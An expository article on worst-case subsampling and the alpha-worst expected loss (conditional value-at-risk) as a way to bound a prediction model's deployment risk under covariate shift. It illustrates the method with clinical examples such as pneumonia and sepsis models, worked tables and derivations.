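# Worst-case subsampling as a test of models under covariate shift: the alpha-worst expected loss and the bound it gives on deployment risk

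## Covariate shift and the question asked before deployment

Worst-case subsampling is a statistical method for testing a prediction model before people use it in a setting that may differ from the one where its developers tested it. An ordinary test averages the model's errors over a set of evaluation cases. Worst-case subsampling finds the subset of those cases, of a size the evaluator fixes beforehand, with the highest average error, and reports that average. It needs no data from the new setting. The method belongs to the study of distribution shift, which covers differences between the data used to develop a model and the data it is used on.

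The standard example comes from hospitals. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients but 0.717 on patients of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, so an NIH doctor who had seen only the Mount Sinai figure would have trusted the model too much. At a third site, in Indiana, the AUC was 0.756, but that dataset held only 39 pneumonia cases and the drop could be chance. Mount Sinai's patients were older than the NIH's (63 years on average against 47), and far more of their images showed pneumonia (34.2%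 against 1.2%).

Newer systems vary in the same way. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that use a commercial model from Epic Systems to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, even though every site had first fine-tuned the model on its own past patients. The two lowest values came from the systems that consisted only of tertiary centers, which had higher sepsis rates and longer stays. Across nine hospitals, an earlier version of the model did worse where more patients had cancer or several conditions at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A model that makes more mistakes on complicated patients will make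 more mistakes at a hospital with a larger share of such patients, even if the disease itself is the same there.

### Loss and the two distributions

X denotes the inputs (age, test results, an image), Y the outcome, and M(X) the model's prediction. A loss ℓ(Y, M(X)) scores one prediction against one outcome, for instance 0 for a correct diagnosis and 1 for a wrong one, or the squared error of a predicted dose. The expected loss is the average loss over a distribution of cases. AUC compares pairs of cases, so it is not a loss in this sense. The hospital figures above therefore illustrate the problem, but the method does not apply to them directly.

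The available data come from the evaluation distribution P, so their average loss estimates the expected loss under P. The cases the model will be used on come from the deployment distribution Q. The expected loss under Q is the deployment risk, which is what the hospital about to adopt the model cares about.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of X changes between P and Q while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. Patients with the same age, history and test results have the same chance of disease at both hospitals, but the second hospital sees some kinds of patient more often and others less often. The density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is how many times as common cases with inputs x are under Q as under P. Since the model and the distribution of Y given X are both fixed, the model's average loss on cases with inputs x, called the conditional expected loss μ(x), is the same at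 both hospitals.

Suppose 80% of the evaluation patients are simple cases, on which the model errs 5% of the time, and 20% are complex ones, on which it errs 20% of the time. The expected loss under P is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.08. At a hospital where half the patients are complex, it is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.125. The overall error rate is more than half again as high, even though the model's error rate on each type of patient is the same.

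A change in the outcome given the inputs is a separate problem. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, scored one model on 198,494 encounters under three common definitions of sepsis, and its performance varied substantially with the definition. Only the labels changed, not the patients or their records, so changing the mix of patients cannot reproduce this effect. The pneumonia study may also involve a change in labeling, because different text-processing systems labeled the Mount Sinai and NIH images, and human curators labeled the Indiana ones. We therefore cannot attribute the whole drop in AUC to the patients.

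Whether covariate shift is a reasonable assumption depends on how Y is produced. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, in *Distributionally Robust Losses Against Mixture Covariate Shifts*, consider it appropriate when human annotators label Y by looking at X, because Y then depends only on X. Their counterexample is predicting re-offending from the type of crime. Income and location also affect re-offending and differ between groups, so if the data omit them, the probability of Y given X will differ between groups. More complete inputs make the assumption more plausible, but usually nobody can check it before deployment, because the outcomes at the new site do not exist yet.

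### When the new site is known

If Q is known, the deployment risk follows from the evaluation data by one line of algebra:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \int \mu(x)\,q(x)\,dx = \int \mu(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,p(x)\,dx = \mathbb{E}_P[w(X)\,\ell].$$

The first step uses the covariate shift assumption that μ is the same at both hospitals. The second multiplies and divides by p(x), which requires every kind of case that occurs under Q to occur under P. The result is an average over the evaluation data, with each case's loss weighted by w(x). In the example, simple patients get weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and complex patients get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted average is 0.8 × 0.625 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.20 = 0.125, the same as before, but calculating it this way requires no outcomes from the second hospital.

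Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and scores on the rest, gives a biased estimate of the loss under a shifted Q. Sugiyama and colleagues therefore proposed in 2007 to weight each validation loss by the density ratio, as *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) recounts.

In practice, an evaluator needs a sample of inputs from the new site. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, use such samples from eICU, a database of over 200,000 intensive-care admissions at US hospitals. They train a model at one hospital whose patients are close to average and estimate its error at three others, one with younger patients and more African American patients, one with more white patients, and one with older patients. To get the density ratio, they fit a classifier that distinguishes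 the training hospital's patients from the new hospital's. Kinds of patients that the classifier finds much more likely to come from the new hospital get large weights.

For one outcome, a raised level of the blood marker BNP, the unadjusted error from the first hospital was significantly lower than the error they estimated for two of the other three. They could not check these estimates against the true errors, because only patients whose doctors ordered the test have a result. Their method also corrects for these missing results. Simple reweighting gave rather wide confidence intervals in the same experiment, so the statistics can be laborious even though the principle is only reweighting. In simulations where the distribution of the outcome given the inputs also changed, every estimator they tried became more biased as that change grew.

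### When it is not

Often there is no sample from the new site because the model is meant for many sites, some of them not yet known. According to Wong and colleagues, Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 health care organizations, with a total of 731 hospitals, were using the newer sepsis model. A regulator reviewing such a product cannot estimate a density ratio for hospitals that have not bought it yet, and any one hospital's patients will change over the years.

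One answer is to collect more datasets. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, point out that this is expensive and sometimes impossible, since no one can ethically gather loan data by forcing customers to change their spending habits. Even several datasets support limited conclusions if they resemble each other or if the evaluator doesn't know how they differ.

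The other answer is to consider a range of possible Qs and look for the worst. *Distributionally Robust Coreset Selection under Covariate Shift* (2025) makes the same distinction in choosing training data. When the test inputs have a known distribution, it uses the density ratio to set the weights, and when they do not, it bounds the validation error under the worst covariate shift. The shift has to be limited, because otherwise the worst Q would consist entirely of the kind of patient the model handles most poorly, and the result would be too pessimistic to be useful. Worst-case subsampling limits the shift by fixing the size of the subsample. It uses the covariates to select the fraction alpha of the evaluation data with the highest expected loss. Under covariate shift, that loss is an upper bound on the deployment risk as long as no kind of case becomes more than 1/alpha times as common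 as it was in the evaluation data.

Even when Q is unknown, P must still contain every kind of case that Q does. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an emergency department and an intensive care unit. Some events in intensive care cannot occur in an emergency department, so no selection of emergency department records can show how a model handles them.

### Why the data must be held out

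All of this assumes that the evaluation cases were not used to build the model. Training reduces a model's losses on the training cases, so those losses are lower than its losses on fresh cases of the same kind. In the extreme case, a network that has memorized its training set has zero loss on every point in it. The worst tenth of those points then also has zero loss, and the test would make the network look perfectly robust.

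Milder overfitting also makes the reweighted estimate too low. If the model in the example of simple and complex patients has memorized half of the complex patients in its training data, its error on them looks like 10% when it is really 20%. The reweighted figure for the hospital with half of each is then 0.075 instead of 0.125. That figure is meant to be pessimistic, but it is lower than the true average of 0.08 for the original hospital. A flexible model probably memorizes small and unusual groups most easily, and those are also the groups that a search for the worst cases ought to find.

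Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, therefore assume that the evaluation data are independent of the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues evaluate on a held-out sample of 10,000 patients in their hospital experiment. Independence can fail even when no example appears in both sets. Zech and colleagues split the Mount Sinai and NIH data by patient rather than by image, because two X-rays of one person are near-duplicates. They also used a separate set to choose the training settings, so that the test data would not influence the model.

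Holding data out removes overfitting to individual cases, but not dependence on the quirks of a site. *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*

A review of sepsis models attributes strong local results to either cause and does not accept them as evidence that a model will work at other hospitals. In the pneumonia study, a network trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. Ranking the pooled images only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861, and a network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the hospital does not help rank images within a single hospital, and there the jointly trained network's AUC was 0.805 (Mount Sinai) or 0.733 (NIH). Testing on part of the held-out data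 thus revealed a weakness that the pooled AUC hid, which is encouraging for the general approach.

### Where the idea came from

The mathematics comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) presents a method for choosing investment portfolios with a low risk of large losses. The usual measure, value-at-risk, is a threshold that the loss will stay below with a given probability, say 95%, but it does not measure the size of losses beyond that threshold. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss beyond the threshold. With a hundred equally likely scenarios and a level of 95%, CVaR is the average of the five largest losses. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed how to compute and minimize CVaR without finding the threshold first, and they expected the technique to be useful outside finance.

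Duchi and colleagues applied the idea to training models. They assume that the data include a minority subpopulation that makes up at least a certain share of the whole, but that nobody knows which cases belong to it. They train the model to have a low expected loss on the worst subpopulation of that size. This is a form of distributionally robust optimization, which trains a model against the worst distribution in a set instead of the one observed.

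In the paper's small demonstration, 85% of the points are on the right of a graph, with a lot of noise, and 15% are on the left, with none. The line that minimizes the average loss suits the right-hand points and has an expected loss of 1 on the left and about 0.8 on the right. A nearly flat line performs about equally well on both sides. To find that line, the procedure has to average out the noise and compare conditional expected losses, because the largest individual losses tend to belong to noisy points on the right. The financial approach ranks the raw losses instead.

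*Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, from 2026, applies this kind of robust training to predicting how long patients survive. In its simulations, guarding against smaller subpopulations improved the ranking of patients in the worst-off group, but slightly reduced overall performance in the most cautious setting. Training a robust model is harder than testing an existing one, however. Li and colleagues observe that the procedure of Duchi and colleagues requires solving a problem with n² variables at every training step, or 100 million variables for 10,000 cases. They add that its focus on conditional losses does not scale to deep networks that can overfit their training data.

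Two 2021 papers addressed the narrower task of estimating a finished model's worst-case expected loss, regardless of how the model was trained. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria considered an outside reviewer, such as the US Food and Drug Administration, who has a fixed model and a fixed dataset. Their method lets the reviewer hold the distribution of chosen variables constant. Li, Namkoong and Xia published a conference paper at about the same time and later expanded it. They also look for the smallest subpopulation size at which the loss is still acceptable, which developers can use to choose between models before deployment.

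The literature has no common notation. Here alpha is always the fraction of the evaluation data kept in the subsample, as in Li and colleagues. Setting alpha to 1 keeps all the data and gives the ordinary expected loss, while smaller values make the test more severe. Subbaswamy and colleagues write this fraction as 1 − alpha, so their alpha increases as the test becomes more severe. Rockafellar and Uryasev use alpha for the loss threshold and beta for the probability level.

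| Work | Symbol for the fraction kept | Setting that keeps the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | α | α = 0.2 |
| Duchi and colleagues | α₀ | α₀ = 0.2 |
| Subbaswamy and colleagues | 1 − α | α = 0.8 |
| Rockafellar and Uryasev | 1 − β | β = 0.8 |

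## The selection function and the alpha-worst expected loss

An evaluator who picks a subsample by its covariates has to decide how much of each kind of case to keep. The selection function h contains these decisions. If h(x) = 1, every case with inputs x enters the subsample. If h(x) = 0, none does, and if h(x) = 1/3, a random third of them does. The subsample must be a fraction alpha of the data, so the average of h over P must equal alpha. Subbaswamy and colleagues define the worst case over all such functions. With alpha as the fraction kept, their definition is

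$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(X)\,\mu(X)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le h(X) \le 1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_P[h(X)] = \alpha.$$

The expectation is the amount that the selected cases contribute to the overall average loss, and dividing it by alpha gives the average loss within the subsample. The supremum (sup) is the highest such average that any permitted h can reach or approach, and this is the alpha-worst expected loss, R_α. Setting h equal to alpha everywhere selects cases at random and gives the ordinary expected loss, so R_α is never below that.

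Suppose the evaluation data contain five kinds of case, A to E, and we know the model's conditional expected loss μ on each. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate μ and may also restrict h to some of the inputs. The average loss is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.15. The last two columns show the worst subsample at alpha = 0.2.

| Kind | Share of the data | μ | h at alpha = 0.2 | Share of the subsample |
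|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.05 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 30% | 0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| C | 15% | 0.20 | 1/3 | 25% |
| D | 10% | 0.40 | 1 | 50% |
| E | 5% | 0.60 | 1 | 25% |

The expected loss in this subsample is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.40, so R at 0.2 is 0.40.

### Filling the subsample from the top

We find this h by sorting the kinds by μ and filling the subsample starting with the highest. E and D have the highest losses and together make up 15% of the data. The subsample needs another 5%, which is a third of C.

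No other selection of the same size gives a higher average loss. If a subsample contains some of C while some of E is outside it, the evaluator can swap one percentage point of the data from C for one from E. This keeps the subsample the same size and raises its average loss by 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.2 = 0.02. Such swaps can keep raising the average until no case outside the subsample has a higher μ than a case inside it.

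The fraction at the cut-off is necessary. If h could only keep or drop whole kinds, the only way to get exactly 20% of the data would be to take C and E, whose average loss is 0.30. That would understate the worst case by a quarter. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give the general formula, in the context of financial losses. If c is the value of μ at the cut-off, the share to keep there is

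$$h = \frac{\alpha - P(\mu > c)}{P(\mu = c)},$$

which in the example is (0.20 − 0.15) / 0.15 = 1/3. If μ varies continuously, the cases exactly at the cut-off have probability zero and the evaluator can ignore them. Li and colleagues write the worst subsample in this simpler form, as all cases with μ at or above the cut-off, and state that the average over those cases equals the worst-case loss if no probability mass sits there.

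The simpler form can be badly wrong with discrete data. For the five kinds at alpha = 0.2, it would average over all of C, D and E, which make up 30% of the data, and give 0.33. When alpha falls just below 0.15, the cut-off moves up from C to D and the average jumps to 0.47. Acerbi and Tasche prove that R, which includes the fractional share, is continuous in alpha for any distribution, so a small change in alpha cannot make it jump.

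The third of C has to be random because h depends only on the inputs, so it can't be used to select the cases on which the model happened to err. Suppose the loss is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then 15% of all cases are errors, and a selection based on the raw losses would take all of them plus another 5% of cases with correct answers, for an average loss of 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.75. Any model with a 15% error rate would get the same 0.75, even one that erred equally often on all five kinds, for which R would be 0.15. Unlike sorting by the raw losses, sorting by μ therefore distinguishes a model with a weak spot from one whose errors are spread evenly.

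### The dual form

Searching over all functions h looks hard when there are thousands of kinds of case or a continuum of them. An equivalent problem, called the dual, requires a search over only one number, η:

$$R_\alpha = \min_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu(X)-\eta)_+\big]\right\}.$$

Here (·)₊ means that negative values become zero. To derive the formula, take any permitted h and any η. Since h averages alpha, E_P[hη]/α is just η, and we can subtract η inside the expectation and add it back outside:

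$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h\mu] = \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(\mu-\eta)] \le \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\mu-\eta)_+].$$

The inequality holds because h lies between 0 and 1. Where μ − η is positive, multiplying by h cannot make it larger, and where μ − η is negative, the product is at most zero, which is the value on the right-hand side. So every choice of η gives an upper bound on the loss of every subsample of size alpha. The two sides are equal if h is 1 wherever μ is above η and 0 wherever μ is below it. The sorted selection meets this condition when η is its cut-off. The lowest upper bound is therefore the worst-case loss, which also proves that sorting is optimal.

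Subbaswamy and colleagues derive the dual by a more general method. They treat η as the Lagrange multiplier for the constraint on the subsample's size. For a given η, a case is worth including only if its μ is higher than η. The objective and constraints are linear in h, so this is a linear program, and a standard theorem guarantees that the original problem and the dual have the same value.

In the example with alpha = 0.2 and η = 0.20, only D and E have losses above η, by 0.20 and 0.40. The dual gives 0.20 + (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.40) / 0.2 = 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40, as before. Other values of η give looser bounds, such as 0.45 at η = 0.10, 0.425 at η = 0.30 and 0.45 at η = 0.40.

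The bound is lowest when η is the (1 − α)-quantile of μ, the value that separates the highest fraction α from the rest. Raising η slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(μ > η)/α times that amount. The bound therefore falls while more than a fraction α of the cases lie above η, and rises once fewer do. As η goes from 0.10 to 0.20, 30% of the cases lie above it and the bound falls, but from 0.20 to 0.40 only 15% do and the bound rises.

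When alpha is exactly 0.15, the fraction above η equals alpha for η from 0.20 to 0.40. Every η in that range gives the same minimum, 0.467, so R is unambiguous even though the quantile is not. Acerbi and Tasche point out that as a random sample grows, its quantile may keep moving between the two ends of such a gap, while the average of the worst fraction alpha converges to the right value. Their result assumes that one can observe the quantity being sorted, but μ is not observable.

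### Conditional value-at-risk

Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced this formula for the CVaR of a portfolio, with the financial loss where μ appears here. R_α is therefore the CVaR of the conditional expected loss, and the optimal η is the corresponding value-at-risk. Acerbi and Tasche use the name expected shortfall and prove that it equals CVaR. Other names for CVaR are tail value-at-risk, mean shortfall and superquantile. *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization* (2022) surveys the spread of such measures from finance to engineering design, defense planning, statistics and machine learning.

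Discrete cases like the five kinds also matter in finance, where analysts often work with a finite list of scenarios. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives the main properties of CVaR for discrete distributions and shows how linear programming makes large calculations practical.

The quantile alone would be a poor test of a model. If the loss on E rose from 0.60 to 0.95, η at alpha = 0.2 would still be 0.20, while R would rise from 0.40 to 0.4875.

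### How the result depends on alpha

| alpha | Worst subsample | R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all the data | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | C, D, E and two thirds of B | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | D, E and one third of C | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | E and half of D | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | E | 0.60 |

R falls or stays the same as alpha rises, because each increase brings in cases with losses no higher than those already in the subsample. This can also be proved without sorting the cases by loss. Multiplying a selection function with mean 0.5 by 0.4 gives a function with mean 0.2 that still lies between 0 and 1. It keeps the kinds in the same proportions, so its average loss is the same. Every average that is possible at alpha = 0.5 is therefore also possible at alpha = 0.2, and the maximum at 0.2 is at least as high. At alpha = 1, h must be 1 everywhere (except on cases of probability zero), so R is the ordinary expected loss.

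As alpha approaches 0, R approaches the highest value of μ. *Data-Driven Analysis of First-Order Methods via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) uses CVaR in this way to move between the average and the worst performance of optimization algorithms. In the five-kind example, R reaches its maximum of 0.60 at alpha = 0.05 and stays there as alpha decreases, because any smaller worst-case subsample is just part of E.

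The scaling argument also covers groups larger than alpha. Li and colleagues define their worst case over all subpopulations that make up at least a fraction alpha of the data, and the larger ones don't change the maximum. In the example, any group defined by its inputs that makes up at least 20% of the data has an expected loss of at most 0.40, even if nobody thought of that group in advance. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states the same inequality for CVaR, notes that it also holds for discrete distributions, and contrasts it with the bound from the mean alone. If losses are non-negative and average 0.15, a group that makes up a fraction w of the data can have an average loss of up to 0.15/w, or 0.75 for a fifth of the data. Using μ to compute R lowers this limit to 0.40.

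### Coherence

In finance, a risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions. Acerbi and Tasche prove that expected shortfall satisfies them for every distribution with a finite expected loss, and Li and colleagues explain what the conditions mean for a prediction model.

Monotonicity means that if one model's loss is no higher than another's on every kind of case, its R is no higher either. Translation equivariance means that adding 0.05 to the loss on every kind of case adds 0.05 to R. Positive homogeneity means that multiplying all losses by ten multiplies R by ten, so changing the units does not change which of two models has the lower R.

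The remaining condition, convexity, requires that R for a mixture of two models be no higher than the weighted average of their separate values. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.60 on C and none elsewhere, and another has a loss of 0.60 on D and E and none elsewhere. Each fails on 15% of the data, so at alpha = 0.2 each has R = 0.15 × 0.60 / 0.2 = 0.45. If a hospital assigns each patient to one of the two models by a coin toss, the expected loss is 0.30 on C, D and E, and R is 0.30, which is below the average of 0.45. The quantile violates convexity because it is 0 for each model and 0.30 for the mixture. Tasche (2002), in *Expected Shortfall and Beyond*, criticizes value-at-risk for the same defect, since it can rise when an investor spreads money across assets. He reports that expected shortfall is the smallest coherent measure that is never below value-at-risk and depends only on the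 distribution of losses. The simpler average over all cases at or beyond the cut-off isn't coherent in general, so the fractional share is needed here too.

Li and colleagues interpret convexity to mean that further errors count for more when a model is already doing badly. The example shows this if the model gets worse on A alone, at alpha = 0.2. R doesn't change until the loss on A reaches 0.20, because below that A is not in the worst subsample. From 0.20 to 0.40, A fills the last quarter of the subsample, and R rises by a quarter of any further increase. From 0.40 to 0.60 it rises by three quarters, and above 0.60 by the full amount. A developer who looked only at R would therefore miss a fourfold increase in the error on the most common kind of case, from 0.05 to 0.20. The average loss would rise from 0.15 to 0.21, so it makes sense to report both figures.

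R is also law-invariant, meaning that it depends only on how often each value of μ occurs. An expected loss of 0.60 on 5% of patients counts the same whether those patients are infants or adults with a rare combination of test results. If errors on some patients do more harm than errors on others, the loss function has to reflect that.

### Averages over several levels

If an evaluator does not want to commit to one alpha, Li and colleagues propose averaging R over several levels, with weights that reflect how much subpopulations of each size matter. In the example, equal weights on alpha = 1 and alpha = 0.2 give 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275. An evaluator who is also unsure about the weights can take the highest average over a set of weightings.

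Li and colleagues show that every measure in this family is coherent and law-invariant. Conversely, any coherent and law-invariant measure that meets some regularity conditions can be written as the highest of a set of averages of R over levels. They acknowledge that this result is essentially the Kusuoka representation, a known theorem from finance. Coherent measures are worst cases over sets of distributions, so the theorem covers many other definitions of a worst-case shift.

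The example helps explain why a single number per level is enough. Weighting alpha = 1 and alpha = 0.2 equally is the same as counting each case of D and E 3 times, each case of C 1.33 times and each case of A and B half a time. These weights rise in steps with μ. Averaging over more levels adds more steps, and can produce any weighting that rises with μ. A law-invariant worst case needs no other kind of weighting, because kinds of case are interchangeable under it and the largest weights can always go to the highest losses.

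The restriction to law-invariant measures matters because the expected loss at one particular hospital with a known mix of patients depends on which kinds of patient have which losses, and no average of R over levels can reproduce it in general. The converse also requires that P be nonatomic, meaning that any group of cases can be divided into smaller ones. Li and colleagues consider this a mild condition. Attaching a random number to every case satisfies it, and keeping a random third of C relies on the same device.

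One member of the family is the higher-order CVaR, which averages a power k of the excess over η and then takes the k-th root:

$$\rho_k(\mu) = \inf_{\eta}\left\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[(\mu-\eta)_+^k\big]\Big)^{1/k}\right\}.$$

With k = 1 this is R_α, and larger values of k make it more conservative. For k = 2 it is the worst case over all distributions whose squared density ratio averages at most 1/α², which is 25 at alpha = 0.2. A population made up only of E has a density ratio of 20 on 5% of the data, so its squared ratio averages 0.05 × 400 = 20, which is within the limit. The second-order measure is therefore 0.60, while R is 0.40. With the same alpha, a limit on the average squared ratio permits much smaller subpopulations than a fixed subsample size does.

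## Which variables the selection may depend on

In the five-kind example, h depended only on the kind of case, and R at alpha = 0.2 was 0.40. With the same model, data and alpha, R can be as low as 0.15 or as high as 0.75 if the evaluator lets h depend on other variables. The variables that h may use, called the selection variables, determine which shift the evaluator tests. Selecting on age imitates a hospital with older or younger patients, and adding diagnosis also imitates a hospital where patients of a given age have a different mix of diseases.

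### Selecting on the outcome

The most permissive choice is to let h depend on both the inputs and the outcome, and therefore on whether the model erred in each case. With a loss of 0 or 1, this is the selection by raw losses that gave 0.75 for any model with a 15% error rate. For a general error rate e, errors fill the whole subsample if e is at least alpha, and otherwise they make up e/α of it. So

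$$R_\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{e}{\alpha}\right).$$

*Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) uses this formula to show that a worst case over individual cases gives no information beyond the average error. A hospital that used this worst case to choose between two models would pick the one with the lower error rate, which it could do without the test. If both error rates are above alpha, R is 1 for both models and the hospital can't use it to rank them. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out that every model then counts as optimal, including those with a needlessly high error rate.

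The problem also arises without a fixed subsample size. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) consider all joint distributions of inputs and outcomes within a given f-divergence of the data (f-divergences measure how far apart two distributions are). They prove that the worst-case 0-1 loss ranks models exactly as the average error does, as long as the worst case is below 1. Tuning a model's settings to minimize this worst case therefore gives the settings that minimize the average error. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the 0-1 loss and too wide a set of shifts, and they propose narrowing the set with assumptions about the structure of the shift.

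Zhai and colleagues keep the wide set and randomize the model instead. In their example, five models each have 90% accuracy, and at least four of them are right on every case. Each model alone has R = 1 at alpha = 0.1. If one of the five is chosen uniformly at random for each case, the accuracy is still 90%, but the expected loss on any case is at most 0.2, so R falls to 0.2. R is informative again because the expected loss on a case can now lie between 0 and 1.

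Selecting on covariates has the same effect without changing the model, because μ(x) averages the losses of cases that share the same inputs. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) states that selecting on inputs and outcome gives a higher worst case than selecting on inputs alone, unless the inputs determine the outcome. If they do, a model that always gives the same answer to the same inputs is either always right or always wrong on them, so μ(x) is 0 or 1 everywhere and R is again min(1, e/α).

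In many image tasks, the image probably comes close to determining the label. Anyone who looks at a clear photograph of a cat will label it a cat, so selecting on the full image amounts to selecting on the model's errors. To learn anything beyond the error rate, an evaluator has to use a loss with more than two values or select on something less detailed than the image, such as the place and year of the photograph.

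### Coarser and finer variables

One set of variables is coarser than another if the evaluator can calculate it from the other, as age bands can be calculated from exact ages. Dropping a variable also makes the set coarser. Coarser selection variables can lower R but never raise it. Any selection by age band is also a selection by exact age that treats all ages within a band alike, so the maximum over selections by exact age already covers it.

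Suppose the records in the five-kind example do not distinguish kind C (15% of the data, loss 0.20) from kind E (5%, loss 0.60). The merged group makes up 20% of the data and has an average loss of 0.30. The worst subsample at alpha = 0.2 then consists of all of D and half of the merged group, and its expected loss is 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.35.

| What h may depend on | R at alpha = 0.2 |
|---|---|
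| nothing | 0.15 |
| the kinds, with C and E merged | 0.35 |
| the five kinds | 0.40 |
| the inputs and the outcome (0-1 loss) | 0.75 |

A low R from coarse variables is weak evidence of robustness, because the evaluator has tested fewer shifts. If half the patients at a new hospital are D, a quarter are C and a quarter are E, the expected loss there is 0.40, above the 0.35 from the merged records. E makes up a quarter of the merged group in the evaluation data but half of it at the new hospital, so the loss within that group rises from 0.30 to 0.40. No selection on the merged records can reproduce this change.

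Duchi and colleagues express the same point formally. To study shifts in only some of the inputs, they treat those inputs as X and the rest as part of the outcome. The covariate shift assumption then requires the remaining inputs, as well as Y, to keep the same distribution given the selection variables. Their example is computer vision datasets, whose images come mostly from western Europe and the United States. A developer who wants equal performance everywhere could select on location alone. Selecting this way covers changes in where the images come from, but not in what people photograph at each place.

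Finer variables cover more shifts, but they also allow mixes of cases that no real site has, and they make μ harder to estimate. Li and colleagues call the selection variables core attributes and leave the choice to the evaluator. A core attribute can be any attribute of a case, such as income or prompt length, whether or not the model uses it as an input. The choice can range from a single simple variable to all inputs plus the outcome, which gives the most conservative test.

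Li and colleagues try several sets of selection variables on satellite images that models sort into 62 categories of land use. The images are the inputs, but h depends on their metadata, which include location, region and cloudiness. Because selecting on all the metadata can be too conservative, they also report results for region and year alone. In a further test, they add the true category to the selection variables because some categories are much harder than others. This significantly raises the worst-case loss for every model.

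Adding the category lets h depend on the outcome, but this does not reduce R to a function of the error rate, because images with the same category and metadata can include both correct and incorrect classifications, which h cannot separate. The test now covers changes in how common each category is as well as changes in the metadata. Li and colleagues also replace the category with a numerical representation of its description in words, produced by the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts. Categories with similar meanings then have similar values, so the selection can take their meaning into account.

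### Holding some variables fixed

Sometimes an evaluator wants to know how a model would perform if one clinical practice, such as ordering blood tests, changed while the patients stayed the same. If h may depend on both age and whether a doctor ordered a blood test, the worst subsample may differ from the full data mainly in age, and then it gives little information about the effect of a change in testing.

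Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by dividing the variables into three sets. The immutable variables Z must have the same distribution in the subsample as in the full data. The mutable variables W may change their distribution given Z. All other variables keep their distribution given W and Z. Such a change in W given Z is a conditional shift. With alpha as the fraction kept, the worst case is

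$$R_\alpha = \sup_{h}\ \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\,\mu(W,Z)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 0 \le h \le 1,\ \ \mathbb{E}_P[h(W,Z)\mid Z] = \alpha.$$

The last condition requires h to average α within each value of Z, whereas before it only had to average α over the whole dataset. If old patients make up half the data and h keeps a fraction α of them, they contribute 0.5α to a subsample of total size α, so they still make up half of it.

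Suppose half the patients are young and half are old. Doctors test 20% of the young and 60% of the old, and the model does worse without the test result. The table compares the two worst subsamples at alpha = 0.5.

| Patients | Share of the data | μ | h, free selection | h, age held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, tested | 10% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Young, untested | 40% | 0.10 | 0 | 5/8 |
| Old, tested | 30% | 0.20 | 1 | 1/6 |
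| Old, untested | 20% | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The average loss over all the data is 0.205. With free selection, the subsample consists of all the old patients, and its expected loss is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.32. With age held fixed, the subsample must contain half of each age group. The young half comes entirely from the untested, with a loss of 0.10. The old half consists of all the untested old patients plus a sixth of the tested ones, with a loss of 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.44. Averaging the two halves gives R = 0.27.

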